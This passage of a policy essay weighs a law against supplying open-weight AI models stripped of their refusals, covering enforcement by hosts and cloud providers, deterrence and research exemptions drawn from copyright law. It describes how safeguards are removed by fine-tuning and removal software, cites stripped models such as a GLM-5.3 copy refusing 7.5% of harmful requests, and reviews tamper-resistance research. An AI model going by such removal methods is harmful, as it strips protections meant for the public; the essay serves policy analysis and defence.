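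Software that can remove refusals from any model is outside the clause, because paragraph (4) covers only add-on files for listed models. A legislature could ban such software separately, using copyright law's "primarily designed" test. It should not copy gun law, because the definition reprinted in the Federal Register (2026) counts as a machine gun any combination of parts "from which a machinegun can be assembled" if one person has them all. By the same logic, anyone with an ordinary open-weight model and a removal program on the same laptop would already possess a stripped model.

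A listed model released with few safeguards would escape as well. If it refused only 15% of the reference requests at release, its refusal rate could never fall by 20 points, so people could legally remove the safeguards it had. An absolute minimum would close this gap by forbidding anyone to supply a listed model that refused fewer than, say, 70% of the requests. This rule would be simpler, because nobody would need to know the model's original refusal rate or who had changed it. But it would also apply to the original developer, so it would require safeguards at release as well as ban the supply of stripped models.

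The knowledge requirement gives companies a reason not to test their fine-tuned models, since a company has to act if it finds a large fall in the test score but can honestly say it did not know if it never tests. Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge would catch the worst offenders, such as a supplier who had read complaints and refused to look into them. For ordinary carelessness, a civil duty to run the public test would be fairer than a criminal charge, and it could be limited to businesses that supply listed models to large numbers of people.

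### Who should set the baseline?

Developers know their models best, but their incentives make them a poor choice to set the baseline. A developer that wanted its model to be easy to modify could record weak safeguards, and one that wanted control over its customers could record as many restrictions as possible. The Volkswagen fraud is another reason for someone other than the developer to run the test.

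An agency could choose the reference requests and leave the testing to independent organisations like those in two of the federal bills of December 2026. The statute should say expressly that the agency may revise the requests, because a court might not let it stretch an older definition. The Supreme Court rejected ATF's interpretation that bump stocks were machine guns, and almost two years later, in May 2026, ATF deleted the wording that had classed them that way, according to the Federal Register. Each time the agency revised its requests, it would have to retest the release version of every listed model. Otherwise, a lower score might mean only that the new requests were harder.

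A statute could borrow its definition of a safeguard from the developer's own usage policy, since most large developers already have one. Qi and colleagues turned such policies into a test by sorting the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited into 11 categories and writing 30 harmful requests for each. But a policy describes what the company wants users not to do, and the model may not refuse all of it. If the statute protected every restriction in the policy, a company could create a new offence by editing its website, and some of the restrictions might serve political or commercial ends.

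The legislature, not the developer's policy, should therefore decide what the law protects. It should name the dangers, such as help with weapons that could kill many people, and the agency should measure how often the model refuses requests in those categories. A developer's policy could still be evidence of what a supplier knew. If a supplier downloaded a model from a page that described its safeguards against such requests, and then advertised a copy without them, the supplier would have difficulty claiming that the loss was an accident.

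## Could a ban be enforced?

The sample clause applies to people who supply weakened models but not to private users, in large part because a ban on private use would be harder to enforce. An authority has to find out about a breach, prove it and stop it, which is much easier with a company that has customers than with an individual working on a laptop.

### Who could detect a breach?

A person can remove a model's safeguards at home without help and without leaving a record with the developer. Police would usually find the altered model only after seizing a computer for some other reason, and they would still have to prove that the owner had removed the safeguards, not just downloaded the model without them. A ban on removal would therefore mostly add a charge to cases against people police already suspected of a more serious crime.

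Removal software is easier to find, because its developers publish it on code-hosting sites and want people to use it. A court could read the code and the instructions to decide what the software was designed for. Stopping its distribution is harder. One developer told NPR that he was working to keep his program available even if the large platforms take down stripped models. Volunteers can copy such a small file to other sites, as they did with the DVD program.

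Stripped models on public hosts are currently easy to find. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* scraped 8,608 repositories from Hugging Face to identify models adapted to get around safeguards. Uploaders might drop labels like "uncensored" if a law made them risky, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found such models another way, by tracing how models on the site derive from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression. Hiding a model from investigators would also hide it from most potential users. To prove a breach, an agency could download the file and run its reference requests on the model.

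Inference providers are just as exposed to enforcement. Gizmodo reports that Abliteration announced its version of GLM-5.3 in a public post on X. An investigator could open an account with such a company, send the reference requests and save the answers without seeing the weights.

A duty on the maker is the easiest of the four to monitor, because everybody knows who released a major model and anyone can test it. The difficulties are deciding how hard a safeguard must be to remove and getting foreign developers to comply.

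### What hosts do now

Hugging Face has no blanket rule against stripped models. Its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker notes that a person can strip a model without designing it for any of these purposes. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before posting anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A strict host could apply that requirement to many stripped language models, since a model that never refuses will also write propaganda. But the policy lets the company judge new kinds of risk case by case, and ConductAtlas found no stated criteria for those decisions.

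Hugging Face has said that, short of deleting a risky model, it may make the model less visible, ask the uploader to make it private, restrict access to it or disable it. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had been stripped of its safeguards and whose page advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader kept another stripped version on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

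This looks more like an occasional response to bad publicity than a consistent rule. Evidence from image models is similar. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) audited popular apps on Hugging Face that let visitors use a model on the site, and found evidence of safeguards in only 3% of them.

A statute could make the host's duty much clearer. The eBay ruling shows how a platform may escape liability for what strangers offer, so the duty could begin when the agency notifies the host that a particular file is a weakened version of a listed model. The host would then have a few days to remove the file and any copies it could identify. It could keep the file available to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked, but having people click to accept a set of conditions would not count as a check.

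Hosts would also have to share information, or the models would move from one site to another. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before removal. The notice helped users, who organised on the chat service Discord, to download the models and post them on Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

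### Inference providers and cloud companies

The size of the largest models also helps the authorities. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes for the Combating Terrorism Center that this barrier is only logistical and disappears once somebody with enough hardware offers a copy without safeguards as a service. He argues that inference providers are well placed to check customers who run such models at scale. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, also says that firms providing access to models are among the best placed to act.

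Cloud companies rent out computers and know who pays for them, but they generally do not inspect what customers run. Requiring them to examine every customer's files would be expensive and would expose a great deal of confidential work. A narrower duty would require them to identify customers who rent enough hardware to run a listed model for the public, and to cut off a service after the agency had shown that the service was breaking the law. The agency would do the testing, so cloud companies would not need to read anybody's prompts.

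### When would a penalty deter people?

In the simplest account of deterrence, a person obeys a ban if *p* × *F* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the person would gain by breaking the ban. The numbers below are invented to show how this condition works, with prison time converted into money.

| Person | Gain (*g*) | Chance of punishment (*p*) | Penalty (*F*) | Expected penalty (*p* × *F*) | Deterred? |
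|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist stripping a model at home | $100 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 | No |
| Company selling access to a stripped model | $1 million | 1 in 2 | $5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Gang planning a ransom attack | $500,000 | 1 in 100 | $250,000 | $2,500 | No |

At these odds, only a penalty above $1 million would deter the hobbyist, and a penalty that large would be absurd for a private act that usually hurts nobody. A large penalty could deter the company, but at $1.5 million the expected cost would fall to $750,000 and the company would do better to break the law. Some sellers of truck defeat devices could similarly treat a fine of about $40 per device as a business expense. The gang already risks long sentences for the attack itself, so another $2,500 hardly matters, and no penalty would deter a terrorist who expects to die.

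Most people do not decide whether to obey a law by calculating their chances of being caught. Many hobbyists would stop removing safeguards from models because it had become illegal, and firms would tell their staff to stop however low the risk of detection. But this compliance weakens the case for a ban, because the people who obey without being watched are mostly those who would have done no harm. A ban on private removal could greatly reduce the number of people who remove safeguards but barely change the number of attacks.

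A ban on supply can work even if it doesn't frighten attackers, because it makes stripped models harder to get. Doing harm then takes more effort and some people give up, which is why Woodward's distinction between determined criminals and everybody else matters. On one cybercrime forum, according to research that WYSU cites, a user who wanted help with scam calls asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a ready-made removal program. Somebody who has to ask that question is relying on other people's work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that criminals also use stripped models to run malicious services, so even organised crime may depend partly on public uploads.

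Hadley accepts other terrorism researchers' view that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and concludes that stripped models suit them very well. Making the models less convenient should therefore deter some terrorists. *Model Panic*, from R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, asks whether restricting access to a capability really controls it or "only controls who can use it easily". For open-weight models, a supply ban would only control who can use the capability easily. That would still help if many of the people who would misuse a model are impulsive or unskilled, but nobody has measured how many are. The benefit would also shrink as removal software got easier to use, because someone who can strip a model in a few minutes has little need for ready-made copies.

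### Copies already downloaded, and other countries

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, switched off in the same way, because downloaded copies work without OpenAI's permission. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* put the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month in early 2026.

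A ban passed today would not remove the copies already on private machines, including models stripped of their safeguards and originals that people could strip later. It could still limit new uploads and hosted services. These limits would matter more over time if new open-weight models kept improving, because people who wanted the latest stripped model would have to find a new supplier. If progress slowed, the old copies would stay useful for longer and the ban would achieve less.

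American export law has mostly not covered published weights. Gomes explains that a January 2025 rule controlled the export of some closed models but excluded models with public weights. The government later rescinded the rule. Export controls on open models also do little to prevent misuse within the United States, according to Just Security. An export rule might stop an American host from serving users abroad a model stripped of its safeguards, but it would not apply to domestic buyers.

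Foreign developers and hosts are harder to reach. Uren (2026) wrote in July 2026, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. By mid-October it had not listed any over allegations that they had trained their models on the answers of American ones, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The Commerce Department had already listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but the company still published GLM-5.3. Listing can hurt a developer's business, but it does not delete copies of its models. Lawfare also describes talk in Washington of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would be the wrong rule for this purpose, because it could forbid the original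 GLM-5.3 with its safeguards in place and permit an American model whose safeguards had been removed.

A country has some hold over foreign services that need its customers, banks or chips. The Civitai episode shows that payment companies can force a site to change its rules. Chips may offer a stronger hold over large services. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule's aim as restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers.

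A future licence could bar the data centre from running stripped versions of listed models for the public. Inspectors could test compliance by buying access, as they would at home. This condition would not affect chips sold earlier, chips made elsewhere or models small enough for ordinary hardware. A stripped model could still be hosted "from a permissive jurisdiction", as Hadley fears, though such a service might be slower, more expensive and harder to pay for than one in California.

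### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A ban would need less enforcement if safeguards were harder to remove. Developers usually add refusals near the end of training, after the model has learned what they want it to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it in the first place.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then used a program to search the training data for those terms. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a second program during the last stage of training to check the suspect documents and restore the harmless ones. The two-step process needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The researchers then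 trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered versions did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those other safeguards.

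This was a large improvement over safeguards that fail after a few dozen or a few hundred steps, but it has serious limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a somewhat longer one would cost little more. They think good training text may be the real obstacle, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker with access to such a dataset would avoid that cost.

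A filtered model can also use information it never learned, and it answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which scrambles the model's handling of dangerous topics, reduced this problem, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for attitudes, such as willingness to help with a harmful request. Hacking is GLM-5.3's most worrying ability, and filtering may handle it worst, because developers may be unable to separate what attackers need to know from what defenders need. *Open Technical Problems* leaves that question open.

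### How long do such defences last?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to about 7 billion weights. But it warned that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses, and advised developers not to rely on filtering alone.

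Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained models to be bad at a subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed most medical documents from the training data and, once every 50 training steps, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker would need 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The attacker would need about three times as much text as with filtering alone for their smallest model and twenty times as much for their largest. The models lost little ability in other subjects.

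The protection is weaker than the twentyfold figure suggests. Glarou and Jaggi trained the model on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20 billion tokens, so an attacker could undo the protection with about one ten-thousandth as much text. The growth with model size is more promising, but the largest model in the study was hundreds of times smaller than the leading open-weight models, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that scale.

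In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. They found that the filtered model could learn its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one after a preparatory change that required few resources and left the model's answers the same. They could also make the unfiltered model look resistant without removing any of its knowledge. They concluded that filtering may give little or no protection against this kind of attack once a tester allows for such changes.

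That conclusion goes a little beyond their results. On questions kept out of the fine-tuning, the filtered model still scored 54% after the preparation, against 60% for the unfiltered model, though with only three runs of each, the difference could be due to chance. Their mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. They prove that even if a model lacks certain information on the day of release, that alone cannot guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to put it back. A regulator therefore could not certify a model as tamper-resistant just by checking that its developer had filtered the data. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) similarly finds that other defences erode if an attacker keeps training.

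### Should the law protect weak safeguards?

Copyright law protects a digital lock even if it is easy to break. A legislature could instead protect only AI safeguards that meet a minimum strength, for instance by resisting $10,000 worth of attempts by expert testers. Developers would then have a reason to build better safeguards instead of relying on prosecutors, and nobody would commit an offense by removing safeguards that hardly worked. GLM-5.3, whose safeguards cost about $1,200 to strip, would fail the $10,000 test.

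But this would leave the law protecting almost nothing. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to remove its safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems* expects that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only make removal burdensome. A safeguard's strength is also hard to measure. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" in the field, because researchers test their defences with different attacks and measures of success. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 models. A standard test of this kind would help a regulator, but a model that passed could later fail if somebody found a new attack. An uploader could then argue that the safeguard had lost its legal protection before he removed it.

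A minimum standard for safeguards fits better in the developer's duties than in the ban on supply. Before releasing a very capable model, a developer would have to try to remove its safeguards, report the resources this took and show what the stripped model could do. The ban on supplying stripped models would apply however weak the original safeguards were, because a stripped model is no less dangerous if its safeguards were easy to remove. For models trained on filtered data, the ban would also need to cover people who supply a version with the missing knowledge restored. The sample clause does not cover them because it measures only refusals.

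Even a strong safeguard would not make the supply ban redundant. Someone who strips a model privately bears the full cost, so a safeguard that takes $50,000 to defeat would stop nearly all hobbyists and many criminals. But if one person pays that $50,000 and uploads the result, 10,000 others can download it for free, and the cost works out to $5 per download. Safeguards work best against private removal, which authorities can hardly detect. A single public upload can undo that protection for everyone, but public uploads are the easiest for authorities to detect.

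## What would a ban do to research?

Police could easily find researchers who broke a ban, because researchers publish their work under their own names, but would probably never catch a careful criminal who strips a model of its safeguards at home. Much of what the public knows about stripped models, including that GLM-5.3 kept its abilities, comes from people who removed the safeguards themselves and reported the result.

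### Why researchers remove safeguards

One reason researchers remove safeguards is to measure what an attacker could do with a model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy not to refuse requests, then fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even this version did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk, and the company said the result contributed to its decision to release the models. Testing only the ordinary model would have revealed little about what an attacker could do with a modified one.

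Researchers also attack safeguards to find out whether they hold. The TamperBench benchmark could not exist if nobody were allowed to tamper with models. Other researchers study how refusal works. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that signs of a request's harmfulness can remain in a model's internal calculations after the model becomes less likely to refuse. If so, developers might be able to repair refusals without reteaching the model what is harmful. Fine-tuning weakened the refusals in that study by accident, but researchers who want a controlled comparison will often need to weaken them on purpose.

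The public evidence is most limited for authorised security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack without needing to remove the model's safeguards.

Nearly all these researchers would break a ban on removing safeguards unless it exempted research. A ban on tools and services could cover the code that researchers publish so that others can check their results. The sample clause would mostly not affect researchers, because it covers only supply.

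### The threat to Felten and the arrest of Sklyarov

Copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks has affected researchers for a quarter of a century. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove its four experimental watermarks, inaudible signals meant to control copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues said they had defeated all four. They gave up the prize money because accepting it would have meant keeping their methods secret.

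The team planned to present its paper at a conference in April 2001. That month a recording-industry lawyer, also the initiative's secretary, warned Felten in a letter that publication could lead to action under the DMCA, and the team withdrew the paper. In June, with help from the digital-rights group EFF, the researchers sued for a ruling that they could publish. The industry groups replied that they had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper in August. In November a judge dismissed the case because no real dispute remained. The letter delayed the paper by about four months, and no court ever ruled on whether publishing it was legal.

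In July 2001 FBI agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas, where he had given a talk on weaknesses in e-book protection. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books, and Adobe had complained. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody. He could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to set the charges aside in return for his cooperation. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

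The charges against Sklyarov concerned a commercial product, not his talk, though people often describe his arrest as an attack on research. The arrest still frightened researchers, because the best proof that a digital lock is weak is often a program that opens it, and section 1201 bans supplying such programs as well as using them.

Congress had written exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but neither clearly fitted Felten's work. A watermark is not encryption, and the testing exception covers accessing a computer or network with its owner's permission, whereas his team was analysing music files. A legislature that tries to list every legitimate kind of AI research in advance will probably leave similar gaps.

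### How the security-research exemption grew

Researchers turned to the rulemaking held every three years to fill the gaps. In 2006, after Sony BMG had sold music CDs whose copy protection opened security holes in customers' computers, the Librarian of Congress exempted research into such flaws on CDs. A broader exemption for security research followed in 2015. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, credits the security community with campaigning for it.

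The 2015 exemption covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices, but it took effect a year later for everything except voting machines. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who had asked for an exemption, sued in 2016 to overturn the ban, arguing that it violated free speech. In 2018 the Librarian of Congress removed the list of devices. In 2021 she dropped the condition that the research must not break any other law. Under that condition, researchers who broke an unrelated rule could have lost their protection from section 1201 too.

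To qualify for the exemption, the researcher must still have acquired the device lawfully, or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer she is testing. She must be acting in good faith to find, study or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use what she learns mainly to improve security. The exemption does not protect her under other laws, such as the federal law against hacking.

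Security researchers thus waited 14 years after the threat to Felten for a broad exemption, and another six for its present form.

### How much research did section 1201 prevent?

Other researchers besides Felten's team faced legal threats or feared them. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found serious flaws in Intel's system for protecting video signals but would not publish the details, because he feared legal action when he travelled to the United States. In 2003 SunnComm, which made copy protection for CDs, said it would sue Alex Halderman, a Princeton graduate student who had pointed out that holding down the Shift key defeated its product. The company withdrew the threat almost at once. Two years later Halderman and Felten spent several weeks consulting lawyers before they disclosed flaws in Sony BMG's discs, which customers kept using in the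 meantime.

Many people believe the law has deterred much more research than this. Security Magazine quotes Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, as saying companies have "often" used the DMCA against security researchers. In 2021, GitHub's *FUD chills* supported a request by Halderman and others for a broader exemption, arguing that ambiguous rules were chilling security research. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar claim about research on social media, and *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* (Stoltz, 2026) extends the argument to researchers and journalists who need automated tools to study the open web. All of them want the law or its exemptions changed, and none of these statements counts abandoned projects.

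Survey evidence is a little better. In a 2016 survey by a working group under NTIA, which advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. But the question was about disclosure, not whether to do the research, and the researchers may have been thinking of hacking or contract law as much as section 1201.

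The short list of documented cases surely understates the effect, because studies that were never carried out leave no papers to count. But security research has grown enormously since 1998, which would be strange if the law had been crippling. The documented cases suggest that the law mostly delayed or suppressed embarrassing findings about copy protection, and that companies usually managed this with a letter, without having to win in court. Such letters put the most pressure on people who don't have an employer's lawyers to defend them.

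### The 2024 request to exempt AI research

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy, a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security companies, supported a wider version. According to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Council and the academics wanted the exemption to cover good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety". They worried that the existing exemption might protect people looking for a security hole in a chatbot but not people testing whether it discriminated by race.

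The opponents included the software trade group ACT, several groups of copyright owners, and the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for anything containing generative AI would let people break into disc players and televisions. The copyright owners argued that the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break and that the real obstacle was the AI companies' terms of service.

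The Justice Department had shown "some support" for letting people who study bias get past such restrictions, according to *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says* (Karpan, 2024). However, HackerOne (2025) complained that the department's policy on whom to charge under the hacking law still did not explicitly cover this kind of testing.

The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption. It considered only online services, because almost all the evidence was about them, and concluded that section 1201 was not preventing the research. A company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account even if the law protects the tester.

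The Office also doubted that the usual testing methods violate section 1201. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is still using a valid password, and most of the trial courts that had considered the point did not treat that as circumvention. Spacing out questions to avoid a usage limit is closer to obeying the limit than defeating it. The Office thought the section probably did not cover prompts written to trick a model into answering, or fine-tuning that weakens safety training.

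The evidence of deterred research did not persuade the Office either. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated tests led to account suspensions. The image company Midjourney had banned a researcher, who then opened two more accounts and finished his project. Both cases showed that companies obstruct testing, but none of the researchers said that section 1201 had deterred them. The Office said that applicants do not always need to produce a threatening letter, but that the lack of a concrete example counted against them when the legal risk looked doubtful. It also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar research without one was illegal.

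NTIA would have granted the exemption, and gave more weight than the Office did to academics' statements that they feared liability. The Office's demand for examples is hard for researchers to meet, since people rarely keep records of projects they decided not to start. But the Office's legal reasoning was sound, and supporters of the petition welcomed it. Cohen called the clarification a win, although it fell short of full protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that such a finding is not an exemption, and that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

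According to a study the academics submitted in the same proceeding, independent testers had concentrated on Meta's open-weight models because anyone can download them and attack them locally without losing an account. The Office found no instance in which section 1201 had hindered research on open-weight models. A ban on removing safeguards would take away the freedom to test these models locally. The Office's reasons for refusing an exemption would then no longer apply, because the law would prohibit the removal itself.

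The security-research exemption came up for renewal again in 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026) warned researchers that they had to petition by 24 August or lose it. The U.S. Copyright Office has since said it will recommend renewal, so researchers should keep the exemption until October 2030. The Office's overview of the classes now open for comment names only the one on repair, so it does not show whether AI research is among the others.

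*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that ten state bills on advanced AI regulate developers, not researchers, and that none contains a safe harbour for security research done with AI. A Michigan bill, for instance, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer worried about that duty might make its models refuse more requests from security researchers, which would lead more researchers to use models stripped of their safeguards.

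### Four ways to protect research

Suppose a doctoral student wants to remove the safeguards from a newly released model, measure how much it then helps with writing malware, and publish the scores. She works on a rented computer and has no lawyer. If the law banned the act of removal, she would need legal protection.

A good-faith defence would require nothing of a researcher in advance. If anyone accused her, she would show that she had been looking for flaws and had taken care not to cause harm. But she would find out whether she qualified only after somebody had threatened or charged her, and a company that disliked her results could exploit that uncertainty by sending a letter like the one Felten received. An uploader could also abuse the defence by writing "for research only" above a public download. To prevent this, the defence should depend on conduct that a court can check, such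 as keeping the stripped copy off public sites, as well as on the person's stated intent.

Prosecutors can offer something similar without a new statute. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The student could rely on such a policy for free, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it would not stop a company from suing her. Companies can also make their own promises. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes standard terms that companies can adopt to authorise testing of their AI systems. The terms remove the threat of a lawsuit from companies that sign up, but they cannot bind prosecutors. A statute would be more dependable. Latvia consulted in 2026 on adding a safe harbour for security researchers to its cybersecurity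 law, *Policy Pulse* reports.

Under a registration scheme, the student would tell an agency who she was and what she planned to do, which might take an afternoon, and then start work. Under a licensing scheme, she would have to wait for permission, perhaps until the model was out of date. A criminal could lie about his purpose, so registration would screen out few people, though it would leave a record for investigators. Licensing would screen applicants better, but officials could use it to turn away their critics, and large developers could lobby for requirements that only they can meet. The agency would also hold a list of people who keep dangerous models, which would be useful to a thief.

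If only accredited laboratories could remove safeguards from models, the student would have to persuade one to take her in. Accreditation would reduce the risk of leaks, but laboratories that depend on developers for work might avoid publishing results that embarrassed those developers. Universities' experience with an exemption for text and data mining gives some idea of the burden. The exemption lets scholars break locks on films and e-books to study them by computer, but it comes with security requirements. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a Dartmouth researcher who spent most of a one-year grant period setting up a system that met the rules, getting films off their discs and organising them. Some of that work would have been necessary under any law, but a student with one rented computer could not have done it.

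Periodic exemptions would require a student to do the most work before she could begin her research. In the current copyright cycle, anyone seeking a new exemption must submit legal arguments and evidence on a U.S. Copyright Office form, normally in 25 pages or less. Supporters must file by 7 December 2026, opponents answer in February 2027, and supporters may reply in March. This process is routine for a trade association with lawyers on staff, which can oppose the same exemption every three years, but not for a student.

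Copyright owners' representatives can also use an exemption's conditions to put pressure on researchers. During the 2024 proceeding, trade associations wrote to scholars who used the text-mining exemption, demanding details of their security measures within two weeks. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the head of the Copyright Office considered the deadline unreasonable and that NTIA called the requests "disturbing". The new rule still lets trade associations make such inquiries for copyright owners if they reasonably believe that the owners' works are in the collection. An AI law that required researchers to prove their security to developers would invite similar demands, so researchers should have to answer only to the agency.

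All of these designs would burden the student more than leaving private removal legal, which is another reason to prefer a ban on supply. If a legislature did ban removal itself, the best arrangement for her would be a good-faith defence with optional registration. Forgetting to register would not make her a criminal, but if she registered before she started, the court would presume she was acting in good faith unless the prosecutor rebutted that presumption.

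Even a ban on supply would affect researchers who wanted to share a stripped model so that others could check their findings. The Copyright Office faced a similar problem with collections of decrypted films and books. It recommended letting scholars at other non-profit universities work on a collection over a secure connection but not receive copies, because it was unclear who would keep the copies safe. A laboratory could likewise run a stripped model on its own machines and let outside researchers send it questions. This would suit people who measure what a model can do. People who study how refusal works need to examine and change the weights, so the laboratory would have to let them run their own code on its machines, or check who they were and give them a copy, as the sample clause allows.

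## Would a ban spread beyond dangerous uses?

Companies have used section 1201 against competitors and repairers as well as researchers. Congress passed it to stop people from pirating films, music and software, but within six years two federal appeals courts had to decide whether it covered garage door openers and printer cartridges. A ban on removing AI safeguards could spread in a similar way, because a developer can train a model to refuse requests that threaten its business as easily as dangerous ones.

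### Garage doors and printer cartridges

The Chamberlain Group made garage-door openers that ran on copyrighted software. In one product line, the remote control sent a different code each time, so a burglar could not get in by replaying a recorded signal. A rival, Skylink, sold a universal remote with a setting that worked on these openers. Chamberlain sued, claiming that the remote was an illegal circumvention tool because it bypassed the changing code to reach the opener's software. Chamberlain also claimed that the remote made the openers less secure.

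According to EFF's summary, Skylink argued that people have a right to open their own garages with another company's remote after losing the original. The trial judge ruled for Skylink, partly because Chamberlain had never told customers to use only its own remotes. Jeweler (2004) explains in *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* that the federal appeals court went further in August 2004. It required a "reasonable relationship" between the circumvention and a right that copyright law protects, as quoted in Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004). Chamberlain lost because opening a garage door doesn't infringe anyone's copyright.

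Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use each one once and return it empty. The printer would not work with a discounted cartridge unless a chip on the cartridge exchanged a code with it. Lexmark also sold cartridges without the chip, for $20 to $50 more according to FindLaw. Static Control Components made a chip that imitated Lexmark's, so other companies could refill and resell the discounted cartridges.

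Lexmark sued in December 2002, claiming that the rival chip gave illegal access to two copyrighted programs, one that ran the printer and one that estimated how much toner was left. The toner program took up less memory than the text of the lawsuit's name. The trial judge still thought Lexmark would probably win and ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip.

The Sixth Circuit lifted that order in October 2004 (*Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.*). It found that, on the evidence so far, the toner program was too simple and functional for copyright. The program that ran the printer was copyrighted, but anyone who bought a printer could read it directly from the memory, so the judges compared Lexmark's authentication code to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

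Lexmark had a legitimate complaint about customers who took the discount and then broke its terms, but that was a matter for contract law and had nothing to do with pirated software.

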